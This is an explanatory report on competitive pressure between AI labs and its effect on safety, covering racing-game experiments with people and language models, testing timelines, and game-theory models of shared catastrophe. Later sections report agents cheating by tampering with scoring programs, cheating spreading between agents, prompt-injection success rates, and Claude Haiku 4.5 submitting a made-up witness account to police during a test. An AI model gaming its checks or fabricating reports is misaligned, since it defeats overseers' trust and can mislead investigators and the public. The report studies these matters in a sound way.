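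Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in essentially every round at 10 percent risk and in essentially none at 90 percent. Its overall rate of one third suggests that it also nearly always played Safe at 60 percent. If so, its two copies settled at each risk level on whichever gave them the higher payoff, both always playing Unsafe or both always playing Safe. But labs, unlike copies of one model, cannot expect their rivals to reason as they do. Pham and colleagues did not report how the model fares against a rival that opens with Unsafe.

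*Humans Are More Diverse* reports that people used a wider range of strategies than language models did. A clustering program compared the first five rounds of 760 players, human and artificial, and grouped those with similar moves and positions. It found eleven groups, and people appeared in all of them. GPT-5-nano had 95 percent of its runs in three groups, and each Claude model had nearly all of its runs in two. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since about half of its runs fitted no group.

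The comparison is somewhat lopsided because it sets 340 different people against 60 runs of each model. It therefore measures how much people differ from one another, but how much each model varies between its own runs. A single person who played 60 races might look just as repetitive. As a group, the seven models covered nearly the whole range from cautious to reckless. Researchers who use one language model as a stand-in for human players get only a narrow range of human behaviour, even if the model's average matches the human average.

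#### More players and different instructions

Copies of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano also raced in groups of three, four and five. In theory, adding competitors makes Unsafe play more tempting, but neither model's behaviour changed steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of its moves, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. GPT-5.4-nano had played Unsafe in about 55 percent of its moves with two players, so adding a third might have made a large difference. But the prompts and payoffs also changed, and Pham and colleagues did not run a matching two-player race.

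In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was in the lead or tied for it and 33 percent when it was last, much as people supposedly take more risks when they fall behind. The order reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk. Leaders then played Unsafe 63 percent of the time, and players in last place did so 50 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues suspect the scoring caused the reversal, because players who choose Unsafe often are more likely to be in the lead.

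Such descriptions, called personas, strongly affected how the models played. Pham and colleagues wrote six, ranging from very cautious to very willing to gamble, and gave them to seven models, five of which were in the main comparison. Moving from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, by contrast, average Unsafe play stayed between 49 and 62 percent whichever gamble they had chosen before the race.

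The gamble measures a preference that a person already had, while a persona is an instruction about how to behave. People might also play very differently if an experimenter told them to act like a gambler. This is a danger for simulations of AI races, because a sentence about an executive's character can make a simulated lab reckless or careful under the same incentives.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment in which the results also depended on the choice of model. Copies of one language model played a developer, a regulator and a user. The developer chose whether to comply with safety rules, and the user chose whether to adopt its product. When users knew the regulator's reputation before deciding, single-round games with GPT-4o moved towards trust and safe development, while users played by Mistral Large mostly withheld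 their trust. The developer had no rival, so the experiment provides no evidence about racing. Experiments that combine a repeated race with a choice about safety are still rare.

### Whether the models understand the game

A language model can reply "Safe" without having calculated what Safe will earn. Pham and colleagues therefore tested comprehension separately, collecting 685 answers to 41 questions about the game, worded in various ways. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that is not among the seven in the comparison.

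| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state from past moves | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

Qwen could repeat the rules but was poor at applying them over several steps. Its behaviour also changed with how the same game was presented. A card listing each move's earnings, progress and added risk raised Unsafe play from 52 to 61 percent without raising average earnings. In another test, Pham and colleagues wrapped the same rules in different stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Some stories changed the model's play when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. The choice of letter should not matter to a player who understands the rules.

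The other models may have understood the game despite these failures. Most are newer and more capable than Qwen, and they may well have got the arithmetic right. The software also gave them the current state each round, so they did not have to reconstruct it from memory to make a sensible move. Planning ahead is harder, because a player has to estimate how an Unsafe move now will affect its chances when the race ends.

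The audit shows that sensible-looking moves don't prove understanding. Claude Opus 5's moves change sharply between low and high risk, which looks calculated. But the prompt included the maximum risk, and a simple habit of being careful when that number is large would produce the same moves. Giving all seven models the same questions would help tell calculation from habit. Until someone does, their Unsafe rates are best read as records of how they respond to a particular prompt.

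### From players to labs

Both studies give reasons to doubt that a lab will do what the equilibrium of a simple game predicts. People who knew the exact payoffs and risks did not follow the equilibrium, and neither did most of the models. Using their behaviour to predict a lab's is much harder.

Labs have more at stake than the participants did. A setback cost a participant roughly £2 of bonus and left the basic fee untouched. A lab that could lose its whole business has more reason to calculate carefully and can pay specialists to do it. Larger stakes might therefore bring its behaviour closer to the benchmark, which would mean more caution than the participants showed at 90 percent risk but less at 60 percent.

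The experiment also lasted only minutes. Participants made about nine decisions, with at most two minutes for each, and played only one race. Labs compete for years, learn from earlier releases and can change their plans mid-project. The reaction to a rival's last move might fade with more time to think, or grow stronger if each release leads to pressure from investors. The data do not show which is more likely.

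The human participants were individuals recruited online, whereas a lab's choices come from an organisation whose executives, engineers and owners may disagree. Even if lab leaders were typical of the participants, an average of 56 percent would not predict what any one of them would do, because individual rates ranged from nearly always Safe to nearly always Unsafe. An average over hundreds of people can describe a large population, but only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI. Language models' behaviour is more direct evidence about labs only to the extent that labs let such models make these decisions.

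Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure and promoting cooperation rather than only on individual risk. They acknowledge that their experiment did not vary competitive pressure, since every participant had one rival and raced for the same prize. Some participants may have played Unsafe simply because it paid 1.4 more in every round. To measure how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition, they would need a comparison group who made the same choices alone or for a smaller prize.

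Finally, no one outside the game could be harmed. An Unsafe move took 0.4 from the rival's income for the round (less than a penny), and its extra half step could decide who won the £2 prize, but only the player who made the move risked a setback. The 56 percent therefore measures how often people gamble with their own small winnings to get ahead of a competitor, not how often they would endanger people outside the race. Participants might have been more careful if a setback had also cancelled a donation to charity, for example, or they might have ignored a loss that was not theirs. Neither study included such a third party, so neither shows how the people who run a lab would weigh harm to the public.

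## Whether real labs face this trade-off

Fernández Domingos and Han wrote the rules of the private race so that taking care slows players down and speed wins the prize. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether safety work slows real labs down, or whether a lab loses anything by slowing down.

Whether labs face this trade-off depends on the kind of safety work. Testing a model for dangerous abilities delays its release, and safety research uses scarce chips, so both resemble the Safe move in the game. Product safety work, such as training a model not to give harmful advice, also costs money, but it helps make a product the lab can sell.

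The game's payoffs give an idea of how much customers would have to pay for safety to change the outcome. Suppose they paid a developer a premium for every round in which it played Safe. A premium above 1.4 would make Safe the more profitable move within a round, but the slower developer would still lose the prize. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, a developer facing an always-Safe rival earns 109.4 over nine rounds if it always plays Unsafe and 59 if it always plays Safe. The premium would have to exceed 5.6 a round to make up the difference, but the whole market brings in only 4 a round.

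### Testing time and the pace of releases

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it was concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). Seven years later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine its new o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

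All these accounts rest on a single newspaper investigation, which drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The comparison also overstates the change if o3 was a smaller step beyond its predecessor than GPT-4 was, or if automated tests now do in hours what people once did by hand. But the people involved described less thorough testing and too few resources, which better tools would not explain. This is the clearest public evidence that competition has reduced a lab's precautions, because it covers both the change and the motive for it.

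By the autumn of 2026, new models were arriving every few days. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests on AI models, lists five new models from Google and OpenAI between 10 and 18 November. Google released four models in seven weeks, or about one every twelve days. At that pace, it could not test each model for six months unless the tests overlapped. They may well overlap, since several of these models belong to the same family, so frequent releases alone do not show that testing is careless. But they make delay a greater competitive disadvantage, because a lab that holds a model back for a month may see one rival release two or three models in that time.

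Labs have also released models before publishing the documents that describe their risks. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to users the month before without a model card, which describes a model's tests and limits. Google published one some weeks after the launch. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its newest model on 17 November, the date Gray Swan gives for the model's release, but the timing does not show how long the tests took.

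David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that the company's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He wrote that releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson knew the process well, but he blamed the company's culture, and a company can hurry because of its rivals, its investors, or staff who are keen to see their work in use.

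The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 treats the effect of competition as likely but unmeasured. Bengio and colleagues write that careful companies "may" be at a disadvantage. They add that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence of how well these work in the long run.

### Research and safeguards that customers never see

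There is less public evidence about computing power, because labs rarely publish how they divide their chips. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had at times struggled to get compute. OpenAI may have used that compute to train models that could beat a rival's, or to serve ChatGPT's growing number of users, which it would have needed to do even without rivals.

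Labs also use their newest models internally before releasing them. According to the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, internal safeguards have often been missing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). These safeguards attract no customers and may slow down the lab's own engineers, so if competition weakens precautions, it is likely to weaken these first. But Chan and Manning's observation does not show that competition is the cause, since a lab might also leave safeguards off because it trusts its own staff.

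### Models that labs held back

Labs do sometimes give up speed for safety. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), an essay by Anthropic, explains that the company trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and quickly attracted a huge audience, while Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to allow more safety tests, and released it in August.

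On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious security flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders repair the affected systems. Anthropic gave up whatever a general release would have earned. But the announcement had some commercial value because, according to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), the public learned from it that Anthropic had built a model that could find such flaws.

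A company can sometimes add safeguards to a model instead of holding it back. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, when they could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

These cases suggest that competing labs don't always choose speed, but they aren't evidence against the trade-off itself. The delay to Claude supports the trade-off, because a competitor won the public's attention while Anthropic waited. We also can't tell from such cases how common restraint is, because a lab has good reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety and little reason to announce that it cut a test short.

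### What customers will pay for

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out when a lab can profit from safety. In his model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency, not the provider, bears any resulting fines or damage to its reputation.

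The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally the firms compete for customers. Although accidents cost the provider nothing directly, it has a reason to prevent them. A safer model saves each firm money, and the provider gets part of the saving through a higher fee.

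Tsoy measures safety training in data points. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b*/*x*^β,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the penalty for imperfect training, *x* is the effective amount of safety data and β determines how quickly more data reduces the penalty. If the provider uses *n* data points and the firm adds *k* of its own, then *x* = *k* + *n*^ρ. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because a provider's general data help less with a firm's particular task than the firm's own data do.

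As long as the firms do some training themselves, one more data point from the provider saves each of them ρ*n*^(ρ−1) data points. Let *m* be the number of firms, φ the share of the savings that the provider obtains, and λF and λP the cost of a data point to a firm and to the provider. If firms pay a flat subscription, the provider adds data until its gain from one more point, *m*φρλF*n*^(ρ−1), equals the cost λP. This gives

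*n* = (*m*φρλF/λP)^(1/(1−ρ)).

With ρ = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a provider with twice as many customer firms does four times as much safety training. It does more because the training happens once and every customer benefits. The whole industry's profit would be highest if the provider did as much training as it would at φ = 1, where it obtains all the savings. A provider that obtains half the savings does only a quarter as much. The firms together would gain by paying for more training, but each negotiates its fee separately.

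Competition leads each firm to do more safety training than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a cheaper and safer product takes sales from rivals. The provider also invests more when there are more firms. But if it charges by the token (a small piece of text) instead of by subscription, it invests less when more similar products make competition among the firms fiercer.

The harms in this model are everyday failures that people can trace to a firm paying for the AI, such as toxic replies, unqualified advice and help with misconduct. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency has little reason to pay extra for an AI that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, because it would lose no bookings if the weapon were used. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their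 source.

The model also leaves out the race, because it has only one provider and safety training costs money but never delays a release. It explains how customers can fund some safety work, but it doesn't explain whether they would wait for that work while a competitor offered a stronger AI model today.

Customers can reward safety only if they can compare how safe different models are. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that most public data about the safety of AI models come from the models' developers. It also reports that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes independent tests will start a "race to the top" in which labs compete on safety as well as capability.

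### Whether labs that fall behind take more risk

People in the private race may have played Unsafe slightly more often when they were behind. If labs do the same, trailing labs' models should be less safe. One rough check is Gray Swan's reward hacking test, which measures how often an AI agent cheats, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. The test runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. The results below come from Gray Swan's tracker and from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

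| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have the strongest models and the lowest cheating rates, and xAI trails on both counts, which fits the idea. But the rates differ as much within one company as between companies. Google's run from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, and Anthropic's fell from 14.1 to 4.1 percent between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A Gemini 4 model led Artificial Analysis's capability index in late October, yet Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs. A model's size, age and training could all matter more than its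 developer's place in the race. The estimates are also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5.

Gray Swan also measures how often attackers can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads, and the order on that test is different. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with a 2.3 percent and 2.5 percent chance, respectively, that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed.

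Even a single model's cheating rate depends on the circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models working in teams. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Low scores on Gray Swan's test also do not mean a developer's models rarely cheat elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

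The rate of cheating is also a poor measure of the precautions that a trailing lab would be most tempted to drop. Customers dislike agents that fake their work, so even a lab in a hurry has a commercial reason to fix cheating. It could more easily cut back on tests for rare disasters, which would not show up in the cheating rate.

A correlation between a lab's position in the race and how often its models cheat would not show that one causes the other. A lab with better researchers may build more capable models that also cheat less. Its lead and its low cheating rate would then have the same cause, and catching up would not make a weaker lab more careful.

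### Telling competition apart from other causes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that competition does not always reduce safety and that its effects need to be established in each setting. A lab may skip a test because it fears a rival, lacks the skill to run the test well, or believes that the danger is small. The reason affects what we should expect the lab to do when its position changes.

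| Cause of weak precautions | After a rival's surprise release | When the lab is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from rivals | Testing gets shorter | Testing gets longer |
| Lack of skill | Testing stays the same | Problems remain despite the extra time |
| Low estimate of the risk | Testing stays the same | Testing stays short |

Checking these expectations would require records from the same lab over several years. The most useful would cover when each model finished training, entered testing and went into use, how much staff and compute the lab assigned to the tests, and which problems it found but did not fix before release. Researchers would also need the lab's own risk estimates from before the rival's release, because a lab under pressure might convince itself that the risk was lower. They could then compare the lab's products that had just gained a strong competitor with those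 that had not.

Some of these records may soon exist. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that frontier labs have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that labs file a digital fingerprint of each model version with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days, perhaps ten at first, before using that version internally for anything but safety tests. The filings would date the start of each waiting period. If every lab waited exactly the minimum, they would reveal less about competition, because the waiting time could not shrink when a rival pulled ahead.

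Outsiders also need enough access to see what happened. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. One of the four, Apollo Research, has since said that OpenAI narrowed its four-month pilot study. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against their users, or whether the company's safeguards would detect such behavior, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

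## Harm that falls on rivals and on everyone else

Testing times and release dates measure how much care labs take, but not who is harmed when they take too little. The private race leaves out harm to others, which Fernández Domingos and Han list as a limitation of their study. The nine-round payoffs for always Safe and always Unsafe are enough to work out what happens when the harm spreads to others.

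### A setback that ruins both players

Suppose a setback for either player wipes out both players' earnings. Each player still faces its own independent draw. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe keep their 68 each only if neither has a setback, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent.

| Expected earnings at 10% risk | Setback ruins one | Setback ruins both |
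|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe, each | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe, each | 61.2 | 55.1 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 109.4 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 4.9 |

Unsafe is still the best reply to either strategy (it yields 109.4 rather than 59 against Safe, and 55.1 rather than 4.9 against Unsafe), so both players race as before. But they now get 55.1 each, less than the 59 they would get if both were Safe. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, whereas the private race at this risk was a Deadlock, in which the players had nothing to gain from an agreement.

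The change depends on the draws being independent. If both setbacks always happened together, perhaps because the two developers used the same flawed method, two Unsafe players would still expect 61.2 each and the race would remain a Deadlock.

With independent draws, two players do better by both being Safe once the maximum risk passes 6.9 percent, compared with 13.2 percent in the private race. But the risks at which a player changes its own choice stay the same. Unsafe is still the better choice up to 51.5 percent against a Safe rival and up to 92.1 percent against an Unsafe one. A Safe rival never causes a setback, so it adds no danger. An Unsafe rival is equally likely to ruin the player whichever option the player chooses, so the extra danger lowers the payoffs from both options by the same proportion.

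Shared ruin does make being Safe less risky in the middle of the range. At 60 percent, a player should be Safe if it is at least 46 percent confident that its rival will be too, down from 68 percent. The threshold falls because two Unsafe players now expect only 10.9 each instead of 27.2, so a player that is Safe against an Unsafe rival gives up much less.

### A setback that hurts only outsiders

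Now suppose that a setback ruins only the player that caused it, as in the original game, but people outside the race also lose *L* points. The players' payoffs don't change, so their choices don't either, and both still race at 10 percent.

Two Unsafe players earn 122.4 between them and two Safe players earn 118, so racing brings the players an extra 4.4. It also causes an average of 0.2 more setbacks per race. If each setback does *L* of harm to outsiders, they lose an average of 0.2*L*, which exceeds the players' gain once *L* is above 22, less than a quarter of the prize.

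The outsiders' loss per setback, *L*, would have to be much larger to stop the players, even if they cared about outsiders as much as about themselves. Against a Safe rival, always playing Unsafe earns 50.4 more than always playing Safe and causes an average of 0.1 setbacks, so a player that counted the outsiders' losses in full would still race until *L* reached 504. The player's gain comes out of the rival's earnings, which fall by 53.6, and the player does not count that loss. So the players race both because they ignore the harm they do and because they can take the prize from each other.

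### What each lab counts

Gan builds a model that separates these two reasons. In it, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research and keeps to it throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all three with nothing. If none occurs, each lab has a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize worth Π.

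A lab's payoff is the product of three terms:

e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*).

The first term is the probability that no catastrophe occurs, where *H* is the industry's cumulative hazard and each lab contributes a third of it. The second discounts money that arrives late, where *T* is the number of months the lab takes and *r* is its monthly discount rate. The third is what the lab expects to have at the end, where *p* is its chance of winning the prize. A month's head start multiplies the lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much the contest rewards speed.

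Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and the prize at three times *B*. Suppose all three labs are equally far along and one considers finishing a month earlier.

1. It gets its money a month sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent.
2. Its chance of the prize rises from 33.3 to about 35 percent. With a prize of 3*B*, that adds 0.05*B* to an expected 2*B*, or 2.5 percent.
3. It also adds to the danger. Let *V* be the cumulative hazard that the industry would avoid if every lab took a month longer. One lab acting alone changes the total by only a third of *V*.

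The lab gains 2.75 percent from the month, so it prefers to take the extra time only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75 percent, or *V* is at least 8.25 percent. Gan calls this figure the racing hurdle. For any number of labs *N* it is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of everything the labs could win, Π/(Π + *NB*), or one half here.

The hurdle under a common rule is about 1/33 of the racing hurdle. If every lab takes a month longer, none of them loses ground, and together they avoid all of *V*. The only cost is that income arrives a month later, so the extra month is worth taking whenever *V* is at least *r*, which is 0.25 percent.

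| Part of the racing hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Later income | *r* | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality (danger the lab adds but does not count) | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(*N* − 1)π | 7.5 |

In Gan's baseline, *V* is high when labs race and falls as they slow down, so a lower hurdle leads to slower work. Racing labs put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the probability is 6 percent.

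Capability research gets 0.06 percent of compute under this rule, which is close to a ban. The labs still finish because their stock of chips doubles every six months. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, they would take 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 47 percent. A lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a rule that applied to all labs.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

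The contest accounts for most of the hurdle because of how Gan chose κ. Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research. At that share *V* is 8.3 percent. The other two parts of the hurdle supply only 0.75 percent, so Gan sets κ to make the contest supply the remaining 7.5 percent. That figure is how strong the contest would have to be for well-informed labs to run a 75 percent risk, not a measurement of how strongly labs want to win. Labs that thought the risk was much smaller might race just as fast for a much smaller prize.

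The contest's share of the *danger* is a separate calculation, and it depends on which cause Gan removes first.

| What drives the labs | Compute for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 75% |
| Contest alone | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality alone | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each lab already counts all the danger it adds, the probability starts at 33 percent, and removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

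The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as much safety in return before it will give up any advantage, and its largest advantage is its chance of the prize. Labs work far more slowly when only one of the causes is present than when both are.

The answer also depends on the assumed level of danger. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. *V* is then 1.7 percent for racing labs, so the contest has to supply about 1 percent instead of 7.5. The contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 percent, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ makes labs choose 50 percent research, because they would go at least that fast without a contest.

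The inputs are illustrative judgments. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed that the prize makes up half the total value. Gan writes that the baseline is a scenario, not an estimate of any lab's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5 to 10 percent, though the questions did not assume a takeoff at full speed. The model is better evidence that the two causes reinforce each other than for any particular split between them.

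Even the common rule leaves out the public's losses. Suppose the public stood to lose nine times as much as the labs in a catastrophe and gained nothing from an earlier finish. A rule that counted those losses would have a hurdle of 0.025 percent a month instead of 0.25, so it would be slower still. But Gan also leaves out what customers would gain from having better AI sooner, and counting those gains would favour speed.

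### Whether a shared catastrophe drops out of the decision

The labs in Gan's model give some weight to a catastrophe, but too little. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that racing players rationally ignore the size of the catastrophe altogether.

Two players, which could be countries or companies, are each able to deploy AGI. Whoever goes first pays a cost *I*. With probability *a* the AI works as intended, and the first player gets its full value *W* while the other gets nothing. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them *D*. The two payoffs are

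first: *aW* − (1 − *a*)*D* − *I*,

second: −(1 − *a*)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever *aW* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

For example, let *W* be 100, *D* 1,000, *I* 10 and *a* 80 percent. Going first is worth 80 − 200 − 10, or −130, and going second is worth −200. Both players would be better off with no AGI, which is worth zero, but each would rather go first than second. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −1,930 and −2,000, and going first would still be better by 70.

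In this example, a player prefers going first to going second if AGI is worth more than 12.5. A player that did not fear being second, and counted only its own losses from a catastrophe, would deploy only if AGI were worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because players in it deploy at an expected loss. A larger catastrophe raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so the region grows. If that player also counted its rival's losses, the threshold would rise to 512.5, which still excludes the public's losses.

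The private race in which a setback ruined both players had a similar cancellation, because the danger from an Unsafe rival was the same whatever the player did. In Tan's model, all of the danger is the same whatever the player does. The argument therefore holds only if the catastrophe is shared and waiting has no effect on whether it happens.

#### If the rival might wait too

Suppose that if the player holds back, the rival deploys with probability *c* and otherwise nobody deploys. Holding back is then worth −200*c* instead of −200, so deploying, at −130, is better only if *c* is above 65 percent. If the catastrophe causes a loss of 10,000, *c* has to be above 96.5 percent. The size of the catastrophe now matters a great deal, because a worse one makes a player hold back unless the rival is almost certain to deploy.

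Tan argues that a country that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so the harm from a nuclear war does deter it. Tan also accepts that reliable monitoring could restore caution for a while if it showed that the rival was far from being able to deploy.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, starts from the opposite assumption, that nobody builds the dangerous AI if both sides hold back. Let *q* be the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. Building while the rival waits is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, compared with zero if neither side builds. A player whose rival waits should therefore wait as well if

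*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of catastrophe is below a certain limit, and a stag hunt when it is above. The limit is 10 percent if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay adds that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more.

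Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, where mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the disagreement to the fact that their players choose before the race begins, whereas the players in Tan's model are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate. The two results are therefore compatible, and the dispute is about what a lab can expect of its rivals.

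#### If the rival uses the time

A rival that is sure to deploy might still use a delay to make its AI safer. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, but the comparison between going first and going second holds the date fixed. If waiting raised the rival's chance of success from 80 to 90 percent, going second would be worth −100, compared with −130 for going first. Going second would be better whenever the rival's chance of success rose above 87 percent. With a catastrophe of 10,000, that threshold falls to 80.7 percent, so a gain of one percentage point would be enough.

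Differences in safety can also speed up the race. If the player believes its rival has only a 70 percent chance of success, waiting is worth −300, and going first is better by 170 instead of 70. Tan calls the extra 100 the "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so among players who trust themselves more than their rivals, those who fear a catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry. Both sides may believe they are safer than the other, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

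Tan concludes that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not by itself slow the race, because it would only make players raise their estimates of *D*. But a disaster could also lead each player to expect its rival to hesitate or test for longer, and then *D* no longer cancels out.

Tan's assumption fits some AI decisions better than others. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic release ordinary models so often that none could expect its delay to keep similar technology off the market. It is much less obvious that a lab would deploy an AI that it believed had a one in five chance of ruining the lab. The argument also assumes that a single deployment determines the whole outcome. In Gan's model, each lab's work adds to the danger, so a lab that slows down reduces it even if its rivals carry on.

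### The false murder tip

Most accidents that AI models cause today add to the total harm. For example, at about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, during a test run by Anthropic, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up witness account of a real unsolved killing (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026). No rival lab would have caused that tip if Anthropic had not run the test.

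Anthropic had told Claude to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described a homicide and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

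The tip did little damage because it went to spam and never reached an investigator, as the police found when they looked for it (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). Anthropic described the incident with several others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent time on a witness who did not exist, and the victim's family might have had false hope.

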